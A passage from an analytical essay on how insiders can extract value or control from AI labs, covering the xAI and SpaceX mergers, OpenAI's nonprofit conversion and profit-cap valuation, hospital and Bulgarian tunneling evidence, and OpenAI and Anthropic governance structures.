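A controller who owns both companies can move a whole lab from one to the other. Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. The Decoder reported at the time that this status required a yearly outside assessment of xAI's effect on society and the environment, and a public report. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* cites state records showing that xAI gave up the status in May 2024. Musk was then suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its mission.

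After xAI gave up its benefit corporation status, its directors no longer had the duties of a benefit corporation when they considered later deals. The change did not involve a sale, so there was no price to examine. The table compares three of those later deals with Tesla's purchase of the solar company SolarCity.

| Deal | Price | Who set it | Who could vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI buys X, March 2025 | $33 billion in shares, with xAI valued at $80 billion | Musk, who controlled both companies, announced the values | Musk reportedly did not ask investors to approve it |
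| Tesla invests in xAI, January 2026 | About $2 billion | Tesla said it accepted the same terms as other investors | Tesla's shareholders held an advisory vote in 2025 |
| SpaceX buys xAI, February 2026 | About $250 billion in shares, with SpaceX valued at $1 trillion | SpaceX's board and xAI's only director | xAI's shareholders, with an additional vote for preferred shares |
| Tesla buys SolarCity, 2016 | About $2.6 billion in shares | The two companies' boards, with Musk heavily involved | Tesla's shareholders, including a separate count of those without a stake in SolarCity |

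The price of X, the social network formerly called Twitter, is particularly hard to check because X was no longer publicly traded at the time of the merger. Musk valued it at $45 billion before subtracting $12 billion of debt, slightly more than the $44 billion he had paid for it in 2022. One investor told Reuters that Musk had informed investors about the merger rather than asking for their approval. If X was worth less than $45 billion, xAI's other shareholders gave up too much of their company.

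The Next Web (2026) gives the values for xAI's merger with SpaceX. The companies signed SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) on January 31 and planned to complete the merger two days later. Under the agreement, each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. Employees could instead choose cash for many of their shares, at $75.46 per share, which implies a price of about $527 for each SpaceX share.

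xAI had one director, so a single person approved the deal on behalf of its board. The merger also needed a majority of xAI's votes and a majority of the votes attached to its preferred shares. Neither count excluded Musk's shares. Shareholders who did not consent could demand the fair value of their shares in cash, so they had a way to challenge the price but no way to block the merger.

Suppose SpaceX was worth $1 trillion but xAI was worth only $150 billion, making the combined company worth $1.15 trillion. At the agreed values, xAI's shareholders would receive a fifth of it, or $230 billion, and SpaceX's original shareholders would lose $80 billion. Someone who owned 50% of xAI and 40% of SpaceX would gain $8 billion. These stakes are illustrative, but in any merger between companies with the same controller, the controller gains from a wrong price if they own a larger share of the overvalued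 company. A controller with equal stakes in both would neither gain nor lose, while people who had invested in only the undervalued company could lose a lot.

If SpaceX paid too much for xAI, the merger benefited the AI lab. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes xAI as having billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses. SpaceX's finances were far stronger in 2025. On this view, the merger propped up xAI and may have tunneled value away from SpaceX's other shareholders.

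SpaceX also took on some of xAI's obligations. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), xAI's subsidiaries had agreed to pay about $20.2 billion over the life of three equipment leases with Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm run by SpaceX director Antonio Gracias. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. SpaceX planned to adopt a written policy for reviewing deals with insiders only when it went public in June, four months after the merger.

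SpaceX's expected IPO price of $135 was about 28% above the price implied by the merger, after adjusting for a stock split. This does not settle whether xAI was overpriced, because investors were valuing the two businesses together and their enthusiasm for rockets could have hidden too high a price for the lab. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports a shareholder group's complaint that the prospectus did not mention that xAI co-founders had left after the merger. If much of xAI's value lay in its researchers, SpaceX may have paid for people who soon left.

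### Tesla's stake

In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders voted on whether the company should invest in xAI. About 1.06 billion votes supported an investment and 916 million opposed it, but the proposal failed because Tesla counts abstentions as votes against. The vote was advisory, and Tesla invested two months later. After SpaceX bought xAI, regulators allowed Tesla to exchange its investment for a small stake in SpaceX, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026).

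Tesla invested in xAI, but Electrek reports that xAI also bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025. Tesla's shareholders may have benefited from those sales, so judging the relationship by the investment alone would be misleading.

Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* that both companies' boards have formed special committees to explore a full merger. On December 3, 2026, Tesla's chair said the terms were not settled. More than half of all Tesla's shares would have to support the deal, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026), so not voting would have the same effect as voting no. xAI's merger had a similar requirement. However, a majority of all shares is not necessarily a majority of the shares that Musk does not own.

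### The SolarCity rulings

Musk chaired SolarCity, and his cousins ran it. Bebchuk and Hamdani cite figures showing he owned 21.7% of SolarCity and 20.1% of Tesla. With those stakes, he would have gained only $1.6 million for every $100 million that Tesla overpaid for SolarCity. But SolarCity was running short of cash, so he had other reasons to want a rescue, including his reputation and his relatives' jobs.

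Tesla shareholders sued over the SolarCity purchase. In 2022 the Delaware Court of Chancery found that Musk had been more involved in the negotiations than someone with his conflicts should have been. The judge also criticized Tesla's board for not setting up an independent committee, but held that the price was fair. He rejected the plaintiffs' argument that SolarCity had been worthless, and gave weight to evidence that Tesla's advisers had examined SolarCity's finances and negotiated a lower price. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2023.

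The SolarCity case shows that a flawed process can still produce a fair price. It is less useful for predicting how a challenge to xAI's merger would end, because SolarCity and Tesla both had daily share prices, whereas xAI and SpaceX were private when they merged. xAI is also a Nevada company and SpaceX a Texas one, so Delaware's rules would not necessarily apply. Even if a court found that shareholders got a fair price, that would not mean a lab's public mission had survived.

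### Acquisitions by Korean business groups

*Tunneling or Value Added?* (Bae, Kang and Kim, 2002) examines acquisitions by companies in Korean business groups, where one family can control both sides of a deal. The buyer's share price fell on average, so its minority shareholders lost. The controlling family usually gained anyway, because the acquisition raised the value of other companies in the group.

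For example, a family might own 20% of the buyer and 50% of another group company. If an acquisition cost the buyer's shareholders $100 million and made the other company's shareholders $60 million, the family would gain $10 million even though the group as a whole lost $40 million.

A later Korean study by Almeida and colleagues, which Bebchuk and Hamdani also discuss, found that families tended to buy the more profitable companies directly. They bought businesses that earned less and needed more money through certain group companies, in which outside investors typically had a larger share. This fits the idea that families keep the best opportunities for themselves. The pattern may also be innocent, because a large, established company may be the only one in the group able to finance a business that needs a lot of cash.

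## Removing profit caps and converting a nonprofit's stake

Insiders can also gain by changing who owns what fraction of a lab, a practice called equity tunneling. In 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit gave up its right to everything above the profit caps in exchange for ordinary shares. Whether the exchange was fair depends largely on how valuable OpenAI might become.

### Cheap shares, forced buyouts and conversions

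The simplest method is to sell new shares to an insider for less than they are worth. Atanasov, Black and colleagues (2010), in *How Does Law Affect Finance?*, give a formula for the damage. Let *i* be the number of new shares for each old one, and *d* the discount from their true value. Let *k* measure how many new shares the other owners buy, where 1 means just enough to keep their percentage. They lose this fraction of their holdings:

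*d* × (1 − *k*) × *i*/(1 + *i*)

Suppose OpenAI is worth $850 billion and an insider pays it $25 billion for new shares at half their true price. The existing owners' shares lose about 2.8% of their value, or $23.6 billion. If the OpenAI Foundation owned 26%, its part of that loss would be $6.1 billion.

If the other owners buy their full portion, *k* is 1 and they lose nothing, however low the price, because they gain on the new shares whatever they lose on their old ones. A right to buy therefore protects owners well if they can afford to use it, but a charity may not be able to. OpenAI's nonprofit had only about $14 million at the start of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report. Keeping a 26% stake through a $40 billion share sale would cost $10.4 billion. The right would help such a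 charity only if the charity could sell it.

In a forced buyout, or freezeout, the controlling shareholder makes the other owners sell. This costs the other owners more if the company first issues discounted shares that they don't buy. Suppose a company issues four new shares for each old one at a 60% discount, and the other owners buy none. Their holdings lose 48% of their value. If the controller then buys them out for 60% less than their remaining stake is worth, their total loss is 79%. The share issue also lowers the market price, which can make the buyout price look reasonable.

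A conversion swaps capped profit rights for shares, a complex transaction in which the two claims may be so different that there is no obvious exchange rate. Atanasov, Black and Ciccotello thought that tunneling in the United States was limited overall, but that complex equity transactions could escape both legal and informal constraints.

### Why a profit cap works like an option

Suppose OpenAI's investors and employees could together receive at most *C*, and the company turns out to be worth *V*. They collect first, and the nonprofit receives whatever is left:

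max(0, *V* − *C*)

Before the conversion, the nonprofit's claim pays off like a call option, a right to buy something at a fixed price. The option pays nothing if the market price stays below the fixed price, and pays a dollar more for every dollar above it. After the conversion, the nonprofit instead has 0.26*V*, plus anything it receives from a warrant, a right to additional shares. Without the warrant, the two claims are equal when *V* = *C*/0.74.

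The table sets *C* at $1 trillion for illustration, which puts the break-even point at about $1.35 trillion. Amounts are in trillions of dollars.

| Company's eventual value | Nonprofit's claim under the caps | Value of a 26% stake | Effect of conversion on the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.13 | +0.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.26 | +0.26 |
| 1.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.52 | −0.48 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.3 | −2.7 |
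| 10 | 9 | 2.6 | −6.4 |

For any given value of the company, whatever the nonprofit loses goes to the investors and employees.

OpenAI valued the 26% stake at $130 billion in October 2025, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. The nonprofit's old claim could still have had value even though this is only half of the illustrative $1 trillion, because a company's price is roughly an average over its possible outcomes. In each row of the next table, the company either succeeds or ends up worth nothing, and its average value is $500 billion.

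| Value if it succeeds | Chance of success | Average value of the capped claim | Average value of a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 50% | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | 37% | $130 billion | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | 25% | $250 billion | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | 10% | $400 billion | $130 billion |

The nonprofit's fair share of a $500 billion company could be anywhere from nothing to 80%, depending on how large a success would be. An accurate price for the whole company is therefore not enough to determine what the nonprofit should receive.

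Insiders have an advantage when a nonprofit's stake is converted, because they know more than an outside valuer about how good the next model will be. An insider who wanted to shortchange the nonprofit would try to schedule the conversion just before good news. Nobody has shown that this happened at OpenAI.

### The real caps and the warrant

The actual value of *C* is not public. It would be $1 trillion if investors had put in $10 billion and could all receive 100 times their money. OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024 would have added $660 billion at that multiple, although later investors may have had lower caps.

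Each sale of capped interests placed more claims ahead of the nonprofit's. If *C* had risen to $2 trillion, the break-even point would have been $2.7 trillion. The nonprofit's position could therefore have kept getting worse even if OpenAI had left the caps in place, which is a reasonable argument for converting.

A company can also loosen a cap without abolishing it. If a cap of 100 times the original investment rose by 20% a year, it would exceed 600 times the investment after ten years. The company could still describe its profits as capped, but the nonprofit would probably receive much less.

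*Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, cites reports that recent investors made their funding conditional on removing the profit caps. The letter warns that removing the caps might move a massive amount of wealth from the public to shareholders.

It also quotes OpenAI's 2019 description of the caps, which said that OpenAI expected, if it succeeded, to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and employees. If the company were worth ten times *C*, the nonprofit would have received 90% of its value, and at a hundred times, 99%. Given those expectations, 26% is a very poor exchange. OpenAI may have been too optimistic in 2019, or trying to impress recruits, but the statement makes it hard to dismiss the nonprofit's old claim as a technicality.

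The warrant gives the foundation back some of the upside. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the foundation will receive additional shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone, but OpenAI had not disclosed how many. If the warrant increased the foundation's stake by 10 percentage points, the break-even point would rise to $1.56 trillion. At a company value of $5 trillion, the foundation would have $1.8 trillion rather than $1.3 trillion, still less than half of the $4 trillion it would have received under the illustrative caps.

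### How much the nonprofit was owed

In 2024, before the conversion, Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported that even valuation experts could not tell whether the nonprofit's claim was worth closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. OpenAI was reportedly planning to give the nonprofit a stake worth about $37.5 billion.

The best public clue to the nonprofit's share was a tax filing in which OpenAI stated that it had no "controlled entities" as the tax code defines them. Rose Chan Loui, who directs the nonprofit program at UCLA's law school, thought this probably meant that the nonprofit was entitled to at most half of the company's future profits. Half of the $157 billion valuation at the time was $78.5 billion, which is an upper limit rather than an estimate and excludes anything the nonprofit might have been owed for giving up control. A limit of half is also hard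 to reconcile with the simple formula, under which the nonprofit would receive well over half in the best outcomes, so the actual contracts may have been more complicated.

In February 2025, a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The table compares this bid with the other figures.

| Figure | Amount | Share of OpenAI's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Reported plan, 2024 | $37.5 billion | 24% of $157 billion |
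| Upper limit suggested by the tax filing | $78.5 billion | 50% of $157 billion |
| Bid by Musk's group, February 2025 | $97.4 billion | 62% of $157 billion, or 32% of the $300 billion valuation reported by April |
| Stake received, October 2025 | $130 billion | 26% of $500 billion |

The bid was more than two and a half times the planned $37.5 billion stake, which made that figure harder to defend, but it is imperfect evidence of a fair price. The newsletter Obsolete said Musk was probably trying to derail the conversion or make it more expensive. He also owned a competing lab, so control of OpenAI might have been worth more to him than to an ordinary investor.

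The nonprofit's final stake was worth over three times as much as the reported plan, mostly because OpenAI's valuation had risen. At the 2024 valuation, the 26% stake would have been worth $40.8 billion, only $3.3 billion more than the plan. The 2025 terms were also better for the nonprofit in other ways, because it kept control and received a warrant.

Control had been a large part of the dispute. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who had advised another AI company on its fundraising, told Transformer that removing the charity's control would make OpenAI significantly more valuable to investors. Karen Blackistone, general counsel at an investment firm, thought a buyer had no legal duty to pay for control separately from the nonprofit's share of the company. Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, a UCLA law professor, thought the nonprofit had to be compensated for everything of value it lost. OpenAI's decision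 to leave the nonprofit in control made this disagreement less important, though the caps still had to be valued.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Mowshowitz argued shortly before the conversion that a fair exchange would leave the nonprofit with more than half the shares. In the simplified example above, a 50% stake is fair if a successful OpenAI would be worth $2 trillion, and a 26% stake is fair if it would be worth $1.35 trillion. Someone who expects a successful OpenAI to be worth $10 trillion should consider even 50% far too low.

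Other critics thought it was a mistake to negotiate over price at all. A former OpenAI employee asked Obsolete to imagine that a nonprofit with a mission to make nuclear technology benefit humanity had controlled the Manhattan Project in 1943. The former employee argued that no amount of money would serve that mission as well as keeping control. Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, agreed and said he could not think of a sufficient price.

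This objection is strong against the 2024 plan but weaker against the 2025 conversion, which left the nonprofit with the power to appoint the company's board. Even so, the nonprofit seems to have given up more than future profits. Altman told Congress in 2023 that the governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, was reserved for the nonprofit. OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's access to its technology by declaring that it had developed AGI. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any with human-level intelligence. Microsoft also made concessions, such as giving up its right of first refusal to supply computing power. The option calculation doesn't include what either side gave up in these exchanges.

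OpenAI's main defense was that it needed to become a more conventional company to raise enough money, and that its success would then leave the nonprofit well funded. It also said the warrant positioned the foundation to be the "single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. Without the warrant, Microsoft's 27% stake was slightly larger than the foundation's. The foundation may well end up as the largest beneficiary, but that compares it with other shareholders rather than with the nonprofit under the caps.

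How much new money would justify the exchange depends on what OpenAI would have been worth without it. If that figure is $2 trillion and *C* is again $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $1 trillion under the caps. The company would need to reach $3.85 trillion for a 26% stake to match that. If OpenAI would have been worth only $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the caps, and a 26% stake would be better even if the exchange added nothing to the company's value.

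OpenAI needed the money, but it had also agreed to deadlines with large financial penalties for not converting. It would have had to repay the $6.6 billion it raised in 2024, with interest, if it did not convert within two years. Obsolete cites a Wall Street Journal report that it also stood to lose $20 billion of a $40 billion funding round if it did not convert by the end of 2025. Chan Loui speculated that the deadlines might be intended to hurry the regulators. Regardless of intent, promising investors a conversion before settling the nonprofit's price weakened the nonprofit's bargaining position.

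The people bargaining for the nonprofit also had other interests. Obsolete found that at least seven of the ten directors whom OpenAI called independent, or their spouses, had significant investments in companies that did business with OpenAI. A supplier benefits when its customer can raise and spend more money, so those directors may have been too eager to complete the deal. Their investments do not prove that they wanted a smaller stake for the nonprofit, since a supplier's profits do not depend on who owns its customer.

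The attorneys general accepted the conversion subject to conditions, and no court has ruled on whether 26% was fair.

### What the stake is worth now

The foundation's latest tax filing values its interest in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides this into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to shares. The rights are probably the warrant. Their value alone is not enough to calculate how many shares the foundation would get, because that value also depends on how likely OpenAI is to reach the milestone.

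The last published figure for the foundation's stake is 26%, from October 2025, which excludes those rights. At the $850 billion valuation reported in 2026, a 26% stake would be worth $221 billion. The foundation's percentage may now be lower, because OpenAI has since issued new shares, including some to pay for computing power. New shares sold at a fair price would not have reduced the value of the foundation's stake.

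Most of this wealth is on paper. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or roughly 0.03% of the value of its equity. It has committed to spend $25 billion, which will probably require it to sell shares or borrow against them. A sale could raise a lot of money for the mission, but the foundation would then have less to gain if OpenAI became much more valuable.

### Hospitals and health insurers

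Charities have also sold valuable businesses in American health care, where 58 nonprofit hospitals became for-profit in 1995 alone. The proceeds usually go to a charitable fund, so the public loses money if the price is too low.

*Are Nonprofits Efficient?*, a study of hospital sale prices, explains why a nonprofit might sell for too little. Its managers do not keep the proceeds, so they have less reason to scrutinize an offer. A hospital may also receive only one low bid, which inexperienced managers may fail to reject. Some of the people involved may care more about keeping their jobs or getting shares in the new company than about the price.

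Nonprofit health insurers have also converted to for-profit companies. When Health Net did so in California, its executives bought shares in the new company cheaply. Such purchases are dangerous because a low valuation can reduce both what the charity receives and what the executives pay. If an insurer is worth $500 million but its advisers value it at $200 million, executives who buy a fifth of it for $40 million receive shares worth $100 million, at the charity's expense.

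OpenAI's employees had a similar interest in the terms of its conversion, because their profits had also been capped. At a valuation of $500 billion, every percentage point that went to other shareholders instead of the foundation was worth $5 billion. Altman reportedly received no equity, so he did not gain in this way.

There are reasons why hospitals might sell too cheaply, but evidence that they do is harder to find. Sloan, Conover and Ostermann (2003), in *Rates of return from hospital conversions*, tested the idea by comparing buyers' returns on hospitals acquired since the mid-1980s with the cost of capital, roughly the return that investors and lenders require. A buyer who regularly earns much more than this may have paid too little. *Are Nonprofits Efficient?* cites another study by Sloan and colleagues that found no evidence of underpricing in about 20 cases. A sample that small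 could easily miss moderate underpricing, but the result is a reason not to assume that every conversion cheats the charity.

Buyers' share prices are another test, though a rise could mean either that the buyer got a bargain or that investors expect it to run the hospital better. *Abnormal returns and the regulation of nonprofit hospital sales and conversions* (Leone, Van Horn and Wedig, 2005) compares buyers' stock returns from before and after states began to regulate these sales. This helps separate the two explanations, because regulation should reduce bargains but should not make a buyer worse at running hospitals.

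Hospitals are easier to value than AI labs. An appraiser can compare a hospital with similar ones that have been sold, and no hospital is likely to become a hundred times more valuable. Hospitals also tend to convert after years of weak finances, sometimes as a last resort to avoid closing. OpenAI converted while it was a leading company in its field, so its nonprofit had more to lose from a low price.

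### The costs of regulating conversions

In the 1990s, a growing number of states began requiring a regulator, often the attorney general, to review hospital sales. Consumer Reports' *Nonprofit Conversion*, a guide for community groups, warned that the potential loss of services and charitable money was still "staggering". It also suggested that local leaders check whether past conversions had protected the public.

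Regulation also has drawbacks. Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2025) studied how state oversight affects hospital takeovers in *Control Without Ownership*. Hospital systems acquired 4.8% of for-profit hospitals each year, but the rate for similar nonprofits was 2 percentage points lower. To find out how much of the gap came from regulation, the researchers compared hospitals in local markets that crossed state lines, as well as periods when attorneys general from different parties held office in the same state. Stricter oversight explained more than half of the gap, and it caused some poorly performing nonprofit hospitals to close.

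The reduction in takeovers did not depend on how well the hospital was performing. This suggests that strict approval rules discouraged deals that might have rescued weak hospitals as well as deals that might have harmed strong ones. The danger of losing a helpful deal was probably smaller for OpenAI, which had investors competing to fund it, but a lab that could not raise money might fall behind less cautious competitors while it waited for approval.

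Conversion can also change what a hospital does for the public. In *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024) used changes in state conversion laws to separate the effects of for-profit status from the financial problems that often precede conversion. They found that for-profit hospitals spent less on emergency rooms and on patients covered by Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Nearby nonprofit hospitals then had more emergency visits and higher costs, which the sale price of a converted hospital would not include.

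### Bulgaria's limits on cheap shares and forced buyouts

The clearest evidence that ownership rules can work comes from Bulgaria. Its government privatized more than 1,000 companies in 1998, and the new controlling shareholders soon began to push out the other shareholders. Atanasov and colleagues had ownership records for 822 of these companies. Between 1998 and 2003, 560 of them (68%) either left the stock exchange or increased their number of shares by at least a fifth in one year.

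Many owners received no offer. Before 2002, a company whose shares had not traded for three months could leave the exchange without making one, and 386 did. Others had to pay at least the average market price over the previous three months, but insiders could lower that average by trading large blocks of shares with related parties. In seven apparent examples, these trades reduced the buyout price by an average of about 72%. In an earlier paper on the same market, *How Does Law Affect Finance?* (2005), Atanasov, Ciccotello and Gyoshev estimated that forced buyouts paid about a quarter of what the shares were worth.

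Cheap share issues were also common. Sofarma's shares were trading at around 13 leva in December 2000 when it announced an issue at 1 lev each, which increased the number of shares by 536%. The other shareholders bought about two-thirds of the shares they needed to keep their percentage. If the market price is taken as the true value, the formula above implies that they still lost about a quarter of the value of their holdings. They would have lost 78% if they had bought nothing.

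In 2002, Bulgaria changed its law to require listed companies to give every shareholder rights to buy new shares in proportion to their existing stake. Shareholders could sell those rights on the stock exchange. A forced buyout required approval from the other shareholders and from the securities regulator, which calculated its own minimum price.

| Outcome | Before the reform | After the reform |
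|---|---|---|
| Other shareholders' purchases in large share issues, where 1 keeps their percentage | About 0 | About 1 |
| Average buyout price as a multiple of company sales | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| Buyout offers that the buyer later raised | 0 of 10 | 10 of 21 |

The researchers also looked at 79 companies that had already left the exchange before issuing shares. The new law did not cover them, and their treatment of other shareholders did not significantly change. This makes it less likely that Bulgarian businesses had simply become more honest.

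They then estimated how likely each remaining company would have been to dilute its shareholders or leave the exchange under the old rules, and compared the Tobin's q of high-risk and low-risk companies before and after the reform. In the first quarter of 2002, when the regulator began to enforce the changes, the average q of the high-risk companies jumped by 40% or 80% relative to the others, depending on how the researchers measured risk. In Kellogg Insight's *"Equity Tunneling" Affects Market Outcomes* (2012), Black, one of the researchers, says that share prices at high-risk companies roughly tripled. Both results may be right, because q includes a company's debts and so moves less than its share price.

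These estimates are imprecise because the typical company's shares traded only three times a year and only 31 buyouts had known prices. The new government also cut the capital gains tax, but that should have affected high-risk and low-risk companies alike. It strengthened the securities regulator too, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the written rules from that of their enforcement.

After the reform, reported profits fell at the high-risk companies compared with the others, and the researchers suspected that insiders who could no longer take shares cheaply were taking cash instead. A typical increase in risk was associated with a drop in annual profit of about 5% of assets, which is large given that the average profit was 4%. Some unrelated change might have hurt the same companies, but the timing fits the researchers' explanation.

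Their numerical example shows how shareholders could still gain. Investors think there is a 75% chance that a company will issue cheap shares, and then a 75% chance that it will force a buyout, each at a 60% discount. They therefore pay about 42 cents per dollar of underlying value. A new law makes both practices unprofitable, and the controller responds by taking a quarter of the company's profits every year. The shares are then worth 75 cents on the dollar.

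Rights like those in Bulgaria would suit the OpenAI Foundation, because it could sell any that it could not afford to use. They would not have affected the 2025 conversion, which set the foundation's percentage. The manipulated buyout prices suggest a similar risk for the warrant. While OpenAI remains private, its valuation comes mainly from occasional funding rounds, and insiders who wanted to avoid giving the foundation more shares might be able to delay one. A stock market listing would make that harder. But if insiders at AI labs behave like those in Bulgaria, better protection for the foundation's shares would make it more important to check the lab's contracts.

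## Gaining control without taking money

An insider could take over the power to choose a lab's directors even if share prices and contracts were fair, because that power can change hands without changing anyone's claim on the lab's profits. The power may still be very valuable. Obsolete reports Mowshowitz's view that control of OpenAI should by itself have entitled the nonprofit to 20% to 40% of the company, or $100 billion to $200 billion at the October 2025 valuation.

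### How votes move without a sale

The simplest way to move control is to create a share with many votes. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company in which every share has one vote. The company then gives the founder one new share that pays no dividends but carries 50.1% of the votes. The old shares carry the other 49.9%, and the founder owns a tenth of them, so the founder's share of the votes rises from 10% to about 55%. Nobody's share of the profits changes, and there is no missing money for an auditor to find.

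Adding board seats can have a similar effect. If a trust appoints four of seven directors and the company creates two more seats for the founders to fill, the trust loses its majority. Anthropic's filing guards against this by giving the trust a majority of the authorized seats, however many there are.

An empty board seat is harder to guard against. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the forum user loops (2026), describes the company's board as it stood in early October, before the listing. One of the trust's four seats was vacant, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie, so he could have decided a vote that the trust's directors would have won with a full board. This doesn't show that anyone kept the seat empty on purpose.

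Rules on related-party transactions are poorly suited to catching insiders who gain control without taking money. They usually apply when an insider buys from, sells to or borrows from the company, and they focus on whether the company got a fair price. A share without dividends has no obvious price, and leaving a board seat empty isn't a transaction. Directors who approve such a change may count as disinterested because they have no financial stake in it, even if it makes them harder to remove.

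Shareholders sometimes vote on whether insiders get more control. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' special share. Such a vote lets investors, but not the public, object.

### Who chooses OpenAI's directors

The attorneys general accepted the recapitalization on condition that the OpenAI Foundation would have sole authority to appoint and remove the company's directors. According to Obsolete, the foundation had nine directors in October 2025, and eight of them were also the company's directors. The exception was Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who leads OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. If removing the company's entire board took a simple majority of the foundation's directors, at least four of the five votes would have had to come from people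 removing themselves. Removing one director who had lost the others' confidence would have been much easier. The overlap is therefore most dangerous when the directors drift from the mission as a group.

If the foundation and the company had separate boards, the foundation's directors might know too little about the company to control it. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, also pointed out that the foundation's directors have a legal duty to its mission, which the attorneys general can enforce.

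The attorneys general also required the company's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' finances, in decisions about safety and security. Directors can consider profits in other decisions, so whoever decides what counts as a safety question has a good deal of power. Halting the release of a dangerous model clearly counts, and Kolter's committee has the authority to do it. It is less clear whether moving half of a safety team's computing power to a new product counts, and directors could weigh profits if they called it a budget decision.

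### What "independent" means

California's attorney general required a majority of the company's directors to be independent. An independent director cannot be an employee or have a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment, but the board decides whether its own members have such conflicts ("in the determination of the PBC Board").

Those rulings decided whether OpenAI met the condition. Altman is an employee, so at most seven of the eight directors could be independent. The OpenAI Files, a project by two watchdog groups, documented that Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo each ran a business that was a customer of OpenAI or stood to benefit from its commercial activity. Without those three, only four directors would have been independent, one short of a majority. The board decided that all three qualified as independent, and the attorneys general apparently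 accepted this.

These business ties don't necessarily favor Altman. A director whose company buys from OpenAI wants low prices and early access to new models, which could cost OpenAI money without helping Altman. But the same director might hesitate to fall out with OpenAI's chief executive when their own business relies on its products.

The rule against employees also misses directors who hope to become employees. Fidji Simo served on the nonprofit's board while it pursued the restructuring and later became OpenAI's CEO of Applications. Her later job is not evidence that the prospect of it influenced her as a director, but a test of current employment could not have detected such influence.

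### The 2023 dismissal

The nonprofit's formal position was even stronger in November 2023, when its board controlled the company and outside investors had no board seats. The board had six members, including Altman and Brockman. The other four voted to dismiss Altman. Publicly, they said little more than that he had not been consistently candid with them. Within five days, they had agreed to take him back, and three of them were leaving the board.

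WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, though it also found that his conduct had not required his removal. But the directors had no permanent successor ready, had given little public explanation, and faced staff who were threatening to leave for Microsoft. A board that can dismiss the chief executive but cannot keep the lab running afterwards has much less power than its legal documents suggest.

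Control of the nonprofit changed hands in less than a week without anyone buying or selling anything. Employees and investors with a financial interest in the company overruled the charity that was meant to restrain it. Whether this corrected a serious mistake or hurt the mission depends largely on whether the four directors were right about Altman, which the public evidence does not settle.

Later directors also learned from the episode how damaging it could be to use this power. If a future board leaves Altman in place, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the directors trust him or fear a repeat.

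### Anthropic's classes of shares

Three of Anthropic's five classes of common stock carry no claim on profits. The table draws on Anthropic's registration statement and Zinner's account of the final prospectus. The "general vote" is the vote on matters that go to stockholders as a whole.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
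| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three of seven directors | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

Anthropic warns that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

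Issuing new stock reduces the founders' share of the profits but not their 50.1% of the votes. Giving shares away has the same effect, and each founder has pledged to donate 80% of their stake. Dina (2026), in *‘Pledged to donate 80% of our wealth’*, put each founder's stake at about 2% of the company. The later filing's figure of 240 million shares each is closer to 1.3%, if the company's share total includes shares it has promised but not yet issued. The next table uses the lower figure and leaves out the votes from the founders' ordinary shares.

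| Members of the founders' company | Their share of profits | Control wedge |
|---|---|---|
| All seven, at the listing | 9.3% | 41 points |
| All seven, after donating 80% | 1.9% | 48 points |
| Three, after donating 80% | 0.8% | 49 points |

Even the smallest of these wedges is larger than the 37-point Dutch average, the highest that La Porta and colleagues found in any country.

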